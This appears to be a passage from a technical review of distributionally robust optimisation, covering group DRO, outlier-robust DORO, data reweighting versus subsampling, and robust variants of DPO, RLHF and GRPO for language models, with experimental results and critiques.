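| MultiNLI, early stopping | +0.3 | +0.7 | +12.0 |

Regularisation alone doesn't improve accuracy on the rarest groups and can lower it. A regularised network can't fit every training example, and under ERM its errors fall on the groups that contribute least to the average. Misclassifying all 56 waterbirds on land lowers average training accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. Group DRO penalises such errors heavily, and regularisation narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, so the gains on the training data carry over to new data.

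The penalty had to be very strong, with a coefficient of 1 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA instead of the usual 0.0001. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty didn't help, and only early stopping worked.

Even with a strong penalty, small groups generalise worse than large ones. On Waterbirds, group DRO's test accuracy was 15.4 points below its training accuracy for the smallest group, but 1.0 point below for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a tuning constant. At $C=2$, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the smallest group and 0.03 to that of a group with 3,500 examples. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by 1.1 points.

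### How much comes from balancing the groups

Group DRO uses group labels and ERM doesn't, so part of its advantage may come simply from giving rare groups more weight. To test this, Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks on samples in which every group was equally common. They tuned the penalty and stopping time separately for each method, using worst-group accuracy on validation data.

| Dataset | Worst-group test accuracy: ERM | Balanced sampling | Group DRO |
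|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Compared with tuned ERM, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 28, 41 and 11 points and lowered average accuracy by one to four points. On the two image datasets, balanced sampling achieved most of the gain, and group DRO's further advantage of 3.4 and 5.6 points is at most about twice the standard error of the difference. On MultiNLI, however, balancing lowered worst-group accuracy slightly, and only group DRO improved it. Groups in MultiNLI differ in difficulty as well as size, so equal weights can emphasise a rare group too much and others too little.

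If the loss is convex, some fixed weighting of the examples always has the robust solution among its minimisers, but this can fail for non-convex losses. Sagawa and colleagues construct a problem with two examples in which the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to a worst-case loss of 1.

### Larger models and memorised minorities

If preventing a perfect fit protects rare groups, a smaller network might protect them too. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020) by varying model size while weighting each group in inverse proportion to its frequency. They trained image networks of different widths on CelebA. For Waterbirds, they trained only a logistic regression on up to 10,000 random features, computed from the output of a fixed pretrained network.

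| Dataset | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | narrowest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | large networks | 0% | above 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | many random features | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error, by contrast, fell as the models grew. Without the weights, worst-group error was high at every model size, so using a small model is not enough to reduce it.

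A large model can fit its training data by learning a misleading clue and memorising the exceptions. Suppose that 90% of 3,000 training examples follow the clue, and that a genuine but noisy feature points to the wrong label in 16% of cases. A model that relies on the clue has to memorise 300 examples, while one that relies on the genuine feature has to memorise about 480. Among models that fit the data perfectly, training tends to favour those that memorise less, so here it favours the model that relies on the clue. That model has zero training loss on the memorised examples, but it mislabels new examples from the same groups.

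A small reweighted model can't memorise 300 exceptions, and their high weights mean that relying on the clue would raise the weighted loss too much. It therefore learns the genuine feature.

Simulations support this account. With 3,000 examples and a 90% majority, a small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at about 55%. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the clue with noise or made the groups equal in size, the large models did best. They also prove a version of the result for linear models, where the large model gets at least two thirds of its worst group wrong and the small one less than a quarter. The theorem requires majority groups at least 2,000 times as large as the minority groups, so it shows that the mechanism is possible but not how common it is.

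### Removing data instead of weighting it

A simple remedy may be to keep all 300 exceptions but only 300 of the other 2,700 examples. By the same count, relying on the clue would still mean memorising 300 examples, but relying on the genuine feature would now mean memorising only about 95, so training should favour the genuine feature.

Sagawa and colleagues found that cutting every group to the size of the smallest worked on CelebA and Waterbirds. On CelebA, a large network trained on 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The small reweighted network trained on all the images had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%. With balanced subsets, larger models did better on both measures.

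Reweighting and removing examples both nominally balance the classes or groups, but only removal changes which examples a large model has to fit. Byrd and Lipton had earlier found the same difference with a network that classified cats and dogs. Removing examples of one class shifted the network's predictions towards the other, and reweighting did not reverse the shift.

The drawback of balancing the groups this way is that it discards data. *Focus on the Common Good* (2021) warns that when there are several groups of very unequal size, this could seriously harm accuracy on the majority. On CelebA, the balanced subset gave an average accuracy of 88.9%, compared with 92.9% for group DRO in the previous study. The two studies used different networks, so the comparison is only rough.

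The Waterbirds experiment is also a case of last-layer retraining. Keeping the pretrained network fixed did not protect the rare groups when the classifier had enough random features to fit all the data. This agrees with Stromberg and colleagues' finding that reweighting the last layer becomes less effective as the number of features per example grows. Removing examples to balance the data worked even with many features.

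### Divergence balls without group labels

The experiments so far relied on group labels. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, tested methods that train without them, including a chi-squared ball and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) over the worst share $\alpha$ of the examples. They first trained a small network on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, to predict who would reoffend within two years. Both robust methods were less accurate than ERM, on average and on the worst demographic group, and their test accuracy jumped up and down during training. The training loss fell steadily, so the optimiser did not cause these problems.

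Zhai and colleagues suspected that outliers were affecting the results. They removed the 200 training cases with the highest loss under ERM, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 cases. On the remaining data, the robust methods were stable and more accurate than ERM.

The removed cases need not have been errors. ERM predicts only 69% of the test cases correctly, so many high-loss cases may be people whose behaviour was hard to predict. To test the effect of wrong labels, Zhai and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data. ERM's accuracy changed only slightly, but the robust methods became inaccurate and unstable again. This shows that wrong labels can cause the problem, but not that they did so in the original data.

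Distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO) reduces sensitivity to outliers by discarding the share $\varepsilon$ of each batch with the highest losses and applying the robust objective to the rest. For the losses 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6 and a chi-squared ball of radius 0.1, discarding the largest loss lowers the robust risk from 2.94 to 1.32, and the discarded example no longer affects the model.

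Zhai and colleagues compared the methods on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments. The task in CivilComments is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the dataset has 269,038 of them. The table shows average and worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | COMPAS: average | Worst | CelebA: average | Worst | CivilComments: average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.3 | 68.8 | 95.0 | 53.9 | 92.0 | 64.6 |
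| CVaR | 68.5 | 68.2 | 82.8 | 66.4 | 89.1 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.4 | 69.1 | 92.9 | 72.2 | 90.5 | 68.0 |
| Chi-squared | 67.9 | 67.3 | 83.9 | 67.8 | 90.1 | 65.6 |
| Chi-squared with DORO | 69.6 | 69.2 | 82.2 | 68.3 | 90.1 | 67.2 |

On CelebA, the chi-squared ball raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points but lowered average accuracy by 11. On the other two datasets, the robust methods did about as well as ERM or slightly worse when used without DORO, which discards the highest losses. DORO helped CVaR most, especially on CelebA, where average accuracy recovered by 10 points. For the chi-squared ball on CelebA, the gain in worst-group accuracy from DORO was well within the margin of error, and average accuracy fell.

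DORO also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average test accuracy across epochs was 8.9 points for the chi-squared ball, 1.6 for DORO and 0.7 for ERM. Worst-group accuracy was less stable, with standard deviations of 19.1, 13.0 and 8.6 points respectively.

The best-performing balls were far smaller than those needed to guarantee protection for the rarest group. For the chi-squared ball on CelebA, the best radius was 2.7, which is large enough to put all the weight on any 16% of the data, but the smallest group, blond men, makes up only 0.85%.

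### Does discarding high losses discard the minority?

DORO assumes that outliers have higher losses than genuine members of rare groups. In *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*, Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022) object that data can easily violate this assumption, in which case DORO excludes members of the rare groups it should protect. On CelebA, the best-performing $\varepsilon$ was 0.005, enough to discard about 814 images per epoch, which is nearly three fifths of the number of blond men.

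Losses alone can't distinguish genuine examples from errors, as a construction in the DORO paper's proof shows. Suppose that model A has a loss of 10 on 1% of the examples and 0 on the rest, while model B has a loss of 0.5 on all of them. If the 1% are genuine, B is better, because the average loss over the worst tenth is 0.5 for B and 1 for A. If they are errors, A is better, because its loss on the clean data is 0. The training data are the same in both cases, so no method can choose correctly in both.

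Zhai and colleagues do prove a bound on the loss of the worst group. If the group's share is $\alpha$ and the average squared loss on clean data is at most $\sigma^2$, its loss is at most the larger of three times the DORO risk and

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}.$$

But the group's loss cannot exceed $\sigma/\sqrt\alpha$, because a larger loss on a share $\alpha$ of the data would push the average squared loss above $\sigma^2$. The theorem therefore improves on this bound only if $\varepsilon$ is below roughly $\alpha/9$. On CelebA, that means discarding less than 0.1% of the data, about a fifth of the share that worked best.

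The best evidence against this objection comes from CelebA, where DORO's worst-group accuracy rose at small values of $\varepsilon$ and declined only when $\varepsilon$ became too large. It should have fallen at small values too if DORO had mainly discarded the minority. The method can therefore work when outliers are rarer than the smallest group or have clearly higher losses, though users without group labels cannot directly check whether either condition holds.

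*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that DORO's algorithm has no convergence guarantee and can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data. It also describes DORO's error bounds as loose compared with those in robust statistics. With squared loss and a bounded fourth moment, robust statistics methods can achieve a parameter error of order $\varepsilon^{3/4}$, whereas DORO's bound on the loss implies only $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. At 1% contamination, ignoring constants, these errors are 0.03 and 0.32.

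Other methods use more information than the loss. Zeng and colleagues compute the gradient of the loss on each example, which indicates how the example would change the model. Members of a rare group tend to have similar gradients and so form a cluster, while outliers tend to be isolated. On Waterbirds, clustering by gradient matched the true groups with a score between 0.72 and 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with at most 0.39 for clustering by image features.

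*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) instead limits the worst case to groups with a simple description. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the examples it weighted most heavily contained a higher share of the true minority than those ordinary CVaR chose. Both approaches use sets closer to the structured ones that Hu and colleagues recommended, without needing group labels for training.

### Choosing a model without group labels

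In the DORO experiments, Zhai and colleagues trained without group labels but used them to choose among the trained models. Test accuracy varied so much between epochs that the choice of model had a large effect. On CelebA, they also selected models by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. The table shows worst-group test accuracy, with $\alpha=0.2$ for all the robust methods.

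| Training method | Selected with group labels | Selected by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.9% | 45.8% |
| CVaR | 49.9% | 39.3% |
| CVaR with DORO | 72.2% | 45.4% |
| Chi-squared | 63.4% | 20.7% |
| Chi-squared with DORO | 65.4% | 22.1% |

Without group labels, ERM had the highest worst-group accuracy, and accuracy on the worst group fell by more than 40 points for the chi-squared ball. Selecting the model with the lowest CVaR on validation data, or the lowest DORO risk, did not change this ranking. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the robust methods need better selection rules, not that ERM is superior. But these experiments give little reason to prefer a robust method when there are no group labels at all.

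Even a small labelled validation set could change that, since checking a finished model takes far fewer labels than training with group DRO. One could also use those labels to train a balanced last layer, so a fair test of a label-free method should include that option.

### Evidence from natural shifts

Researchers built Waterbirds by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so its misleading clue is unusually strong and easy to define. CivilComments belongs to WILDS, a collection of datasets for testing models under real-world shifts. Its groups combine toxicity with mentions of identities such as gender, religion and race. On CivilComments, the best label-free method in the DORO study improved worst-group accuracy by only 3.4 points over ERM, compared with 18 points on CelebA.

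DomainBed, a benchmark by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, is harder because the test images come from a setting missing from the training data. Reweighting can help only if it leads the model to learn features that also work in the new setting. Zhai and colleagues note that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found it difficult to select models when the target setting is unknown.

*Contextures* (2025), a doctoral thesis that revisits the DORO experiments, cites earlier evidence that many robust training methods don't generalise better under distribution shift. It describes this kind of generalisation as much harder than solving the DRO problem itself. It also warns that giving one kind of data more weight in pretraining need not improve later performance on that kind of data.

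Most of the experiments above date from 2018 to 2021 and used ResNet and BERT models, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence of current performance. Kim and colleagues' 2026 study of tabular data, described earlier, gives more recent evidence from a pretrained model.

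## Experiments with language models: data mixtures and preference training

Reweighting can affect large language models despite their billions of parameters, as long as their training losses stay above zero and unequal. In recent tests on models with up to eight billion parameters, robust objectives often improved scores on new tasks or preferences. But in the widest comparison of radii, large divergence balls made some models much less accurate.

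### Pretraining and worst-case mixtures

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. If it is trained on each text only once, it can't memorise that text before its loss is computed. Even a perfect model has a positive average loss, because several continuations are often plausible. If two are equally likely, the lowest possible average loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The penalty therefore doesn't vanish as it does at interpolation, and the weights given to different kinds of text can change the model. This argument is weaker for a small dataset repeated many times in training.

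Oren and co-authors (2019) trained language models against worst-case mixtures of topics. *DoReMi* (2023) used group DRO on a small proxy model to set the data weights for a larger one, whose training examples are then sampled from each domain in proportion to its weight. On The Pile, a text collection with many domains, proxies with 280 million and one billion parameters produced different weights. The worst-case mixture depends on the model as well as the data, so weights from a small proxy may not suit a much larger model.

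Some domains are inherently harder to predict than others, which complicates the choice of mixture. Suppose that one domain has a loss of 3.0 that can fall only to 2.9, while another has a loss of 2.0 that can fall to 1.0. Group DRO on the raw losses puts its weight on the first domain, where there is little left to learn. Subtracting the loss of a good reference model shifts the weight to the second domain, because the remaining gaps are 0.1 and 1.0.

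### Direct preference optimisation

After pretraining, developers often train a model on human preferences. Each example contains a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. One approach trains a separate reward model to score responses, then uses reinforcement learning to increase the score. It maximises

$$\mathbb E\big[\text{reward}(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

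where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its starting point, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the penalty holds it there.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. The best solution of the problem above is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$, so the reward equals $\beta\ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. Substituting the reward difference into a logistic model of the annotator's choice gives the loss

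$$\ell=\ln\big(1+e^{-\beta h}\big),\qquad h=\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Preference datasets are small enough to train on several times, so training could come closer to interpolation than in pretraining. But a small $\beta$ keeps the losses high. At $\beta=0.01$, the loss is 0.69 before training, 0.64 when $h=10$ and 0.31 when $h=100$, and it reaches 0.01 only at about $h=460$. A model can therefore favour the right response more than it did at the start of training, in every pair, and still have a loss far from zero.

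Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, used this value of $\beta$ for their larger models. They describe DPO as early stopping after two passes through the data, a good fit after four and an overfit after six. For a one-billion-parameter model, the average scores on six groups of tests fell by at most two percentage points between the second and sixth passes. The label "overfit" doesn't show that the training losses were close to zero.

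### Two different uses of KL

Robust preference training can use KL divergence in two unrelated ways. A KL ball limits how far the worst-case weights of the preference examples can be from their original values. The KL penalty in the reward objective limits how far training can change the probabilities of the responses. If the ball's radius is zero, the examples keep their original weights, but ordinary DPO still includes the penalty through $\beta$.

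Suppose there is one prompt with two responses, A and B, which the starting model gives equal probability, and 70% of annotators prefer A. Let $q$ be the share who prefer A under the worst-case distribution. DPO then gives A the odds

$$\Big(\frac{q}{1-q}\Big)^{1/\beta}.$$

A chi-squared ball of radius 0.024 lowers $q$ from 70% to 60%.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Probability of A, no ball | Radius 0.024 | Radius 0.095 or more |
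|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 98.3% | 50% |

The ball changes the preference the model learns, and $\beta$ determines how strongly the model acts on it. At a radius of 0.095, the annotators are evenly split in the worst case, so the robust solution is the starting model at any $\beta$. More generally, if preferences conflict so that no model can fit them all, a large enough ball can make it optimal to learn nothing. Similarly, a large ball seemed to leave some of Hu and colleagues' linear classifiers barely distinguishing between examples.

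The chi-squared divergence also has both uses. Xu and colleagues describe χPO, a method by Huang and co-authors that uses it as a penalty to discourage the model from exploiting errors in the estimated reward. The penalty keeps the model close to its starting point and doesn't reweight the preference data, so χPO's success is not evidence for a chi-squared ball.

### KL balls with a fixed temperature

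Xu and colleagues define KLDPO, a robust version of DPO, as minimising the worst-case DPO loss over a KL ball around the preference data. In practice they fix a temperature $\tau$ instead of a radius, and within each batch they give example $i$ a weight proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, where $\ell_i$ is its loss. This corresponds to fixing the multiplier $\lambda$ in the dual form, so the radius changes with the spread of the losses. At the start of training all losses are equal, so the weights are equal too. Later, while the losses' standard deviation $s$ is small compared with $\tau$, the radius is roughly $s^2/(2\tau^2)$.

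Small temperatures can produce extreme weights. Suppose that $\beta=0.01$ and that half the pairs in a batch have $h=5$ and the other half $h=-5$. Their losses are 0.668 and 0.718, respectively. The table shows how this difference would affect the weights at the temperatures used in the experiments.

| Temperature $\tau$ | Model size (parameters) | Weight of a high-loss pair relative to a low-loss one | KL radius |
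|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 billion | 1.6 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 1 billion | 2.7 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 8 billion | 148 | 0.65 |
| 0.005 | 3 and 8 billion | 22,000 | 0.69 |

In this example the radius cannot exceed $\ln 2$ because half the pairs share the highest loss. In the experiment's batches of 128 pairs, a single pair could take all the weight at a radius of 4.9.

Xu and colleagues also trained a Wasserstein version, WDPO, which penalises the sensitivity of the loss to its input. They first tested both versions on GPT-2, a small older model, using artificial preferences that mixed scores for fear and anger. Training emphasised fear, and the tests gradually shifted the preference towards anger. DPO did best near the training mixture but declined sharply as the preference shifted, while the robust versions stayed stable.

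In another test, they trained a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model on pairs of objectives such as truthfulness and complexity, with preferences supplied by an automated reward model. They scored the trained models on five objectives, including three not used in training. Both robust methods did better than DPO on all five.

The last test used public benchmarks to evaluate LLaMA models trained on the best and worst of ten responses to each prompt, as ranked by the same reward model. The scores below are percentages.

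| Model size and method | Following instructions (IFEval) | Mathematics (MATH) | Multistep reasoning (MuSR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, DPO | 48 | 8 | 35 |
| 1 billion, KLDPO, $\tau=0.05$ | 56 | 8 | 32 |
| 3 billion, DPO | 55 | 8 | 36 |
| 3 billion, KLDPO, $\tau=0.005$ | 74 | 19 | 35 |
| 8 billion, DPO | 62 | 3 | 44 |
| 8 billion, KLDPO, $\tau=0.01$ | 75 | 22 | 36 |
| 8 billion, KLDPO, $\tau=0.005$ | 72 | 24 | 34 |

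On the other three benchmarks, the differences between the methods were at most four percentage points.

Without scores for the starting models, we can't tell how much KLDPO improved these abilities and how much DPO damaged them. DPO plausibly did damage them, since the largest model's instruction score fell from 62% to 53% when DPO continued from two passes to four. If so, KLDPO might do better partly because it preserves more of what the model could already do.

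The benchmark results also don't test the guarantee that a KL ball provides. Mathematics questions that never appeared in the preference pairs lie outside the ball. A dataset in which an annotator reverses a choice also lies outside it, unless the reversed choice already appears as another example. The comparison uses at most two temperatures per model, so it can't show where a larger ball would start to do harm.

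### A test across radii

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, tested total variation balls with radii from 0.1 to 1, calculating the worst-case weights separately for each batch. A ball of radius $r$ moves a share $r$ of the weight to the pair with the highest loss, so a radius of 1 puts all the weight on that pair.

These balls are large. The hardest pair has at least a share $r$ of the weight, so the effective sample size is at most $1/r^2$, whatever the batch size. That limit is 25 pairs at a radius of 0.2 and about six at 0.4. In a batch of 64, the worst-case weights at a radius of 0.4 would have a chi-squared divergence of 5.3.

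They trained the two-billion-parameter model Gemma on 400,000 preference examples from the Unified-Feedback dataset. The first column of results shows how often separate reward models identified the better of two responses in a different test collection, RewardBench, averaged over four categories. The other columns show how often DPO models did so on held-out examples from Unified-Feedback and on two other datasets. All figures are percentages.

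| Total variation radius | Reward model, RewardBench | DPO, Unified-Feedback | DPO, HHH Alignment | DPO, MT Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.3 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 61.9 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.6 | 56.2 | 63.8 | 69.3 | 64.1 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

The reward model's improvement at a radius of 0.2 is smaller than its margin of error. Its accuracy on reasoning rose from 66.8% to 71.4%, but its accuracy on difficult chat examples fell from 45.0% to 42.5%. Above 0.2, average accuracy drops sharply, and at a radius of 1 it is no better than guessing.

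Mandal and colleagues attribute the drop to the very large class of shifts the model must withstand. Unstable training may also contribute. At a radius of 1, the standard error of 8.7 points over five runs implies a standard deviation of about 19 points between runs. Their detailed results for reasoning, from a single run, show no collapse at large radii. When one pair determines each gradient, some runs may fail to train, which is a different problem from reaching a stable but over-conservative solution.

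DPO tolerated much larger balls. Its accuracy on the training dataset kept rising as the radius grew, which protection against a shift can't explain. On the other two datasets, accuracy peaked at radii of 0.8 and 0.4. DPO may be less fragile because it starts from a model that already works and its KL penalty discourages large changes to that model. Reward training has no such penalty. The best radius differed between tests, and users would need a way to choose it without seeing the final test results.

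The third comparison used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, on only 5,000 examples. Each PPO run used a reward model trained at the same radius. Scores on the two outside datasets showed no clear trend across radii. At a radius of 1, where reward models averaged 46% accuracy, the PPO scores were within half a point of those from standard training. PPO may therefore have changed the model too little to test robustness, unless the run used one of the more accurate reward models at that radius.

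### Balls around newly generated responses

Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, apply DRO to a method called REBEL. In each round, the current model $\pi_t$ generates two responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. Training then minimises the squared difference

$$\Big(\frac1\eta\Big[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2\mid x)}\Big]-\big[\text{reward}(x,y_1)-\text{reward}(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2,$$

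where $\eta$ is here a step size. The ball surrounds the newly generated examples, while the implicit KL penalty keeps the model close to its version from the previous round.

For log-linear models, which use fixed features, Xu and colleagues proved that the parameter error of robust DPO shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving this bound takes 16 times as much data. Sahu and Wells prove a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ for REBEL with KL and Wasserstein balls, up to logarithmic factors, so halving their bound takes about four times as much data. They conclude that robustness does not reduce statistical efficiency. However, the constant in their KL bound grows exponentially as the smallest permitted multiplier $\lambda$ falls. Their bound also measures error relative to the robust solution, so it does not show that this solution is better for users.

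LLaMA models were trained on one set of prompts and tested on HH-RLHF, a separate dataset of human preferences. A "win" means that the trained model gives the preferred response a higher probability, relative to the rejected one, than the starting model did.

| Method | Wins, 1 billion parameters | Wins, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1% | 72.9% |
| KLDPO | 74.1% | 75.4% |
| REBEL | 73.8% | 75.0% |
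| REBEL with KL | 76.4% | 77.3% |
| REBEL with chi-squared | 77.3% | 78.0% |

The reported uncertainties are between 1.1 and 1.6 percentage points, so the difference between KL and chi-squared is not convincing. The measure also doesn't show whether people would prefer the responses the trained model generates.

The published chi-squared formula has $\sqrt{2r}$ where the dual form given earlier has $\sqrt{1+2r}$, an error that makes the radius hard to interpret. For stated radii above 0.5, the published formula is correct for a radius smaller by 0.5. Below 0.5, the expression has no minimum, because lowering the threshold reduces it without limit. The program described in the paper still returns an answer because it searches a finite list of thresholds, but the resulting weights need not belong to a ball of the stated size.

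### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies group DRO to mathematical problems whose answers a program can check. It groups the problems by how often the model has recently solved them within eight attempts, and regroups them as the model improves. As in the earlier group DRO algorithm, the weights depend exponentially on the groups' losses and there is no radius to choose, but an entropy penalty keeps the weight from going entirely to the group with the highest loss.

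The baseline is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), where "group" means several answers to the same problem. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If one of four answers is correct, it gets 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If all four are marked wrong, every value is zero and the problem provides no reward signal, however much weight it has. A problem with a wrong answer key may therefore do less damage in GRPO than a mislabelled example does in supervised training.

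The data weights also depend on the separate KL penalty, because Panaganti and colleagues include it in the loss that determines them. The standardised rewards for each problem average to zero, so at the start of an update, before the model has changed, the loss in their formula is just the KL penalty. Groups on which the model has moved furthest from its starting point can therefore gain weight, even if they are not the hardest.

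A second method changes the number of attempts per problem instead of the weights. If group $b$ has share $p_b$ and its gradient estimates have variance $v_b/n_b$ with $n_b$ attempts, we can minimise

$$\sum_b p_b\frac{v_b}{n_b}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_b p_b n_b=\bar n,$$

where $\bar n$ is the permitted average number of attempts. The solution makes $n_b$ proportional to $\sqrt{v_b}$, so a group with four times the variance gets twice as many attempts.

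Three Qwen3 models were trained on about 14,100 problems and scored by the share of test problems they solved at least once in eight attempts. The table shows the improvement over GRPO as a fraction of GRPO's score.

| Model size | Reweighted problems | Reallocated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 9.7% | 10.6% |
| 4 billion | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| 8 billion | 9.0% | 9.2% |

Panaganti and colleagues report that the weight moved towards problems at the edge of the model's ability, in groups 6 to 8. Their description of the groups is inconsistent, because they define group 0 as problems with success rates below 10% but describe it as solved in a figure caption. Reallocating attempts gave similar gains without training against a worst-case mixture of problems. Some of the benefit could therefore come from better use of a fixed amount of computation rather than from protection against a change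 in the distribution.
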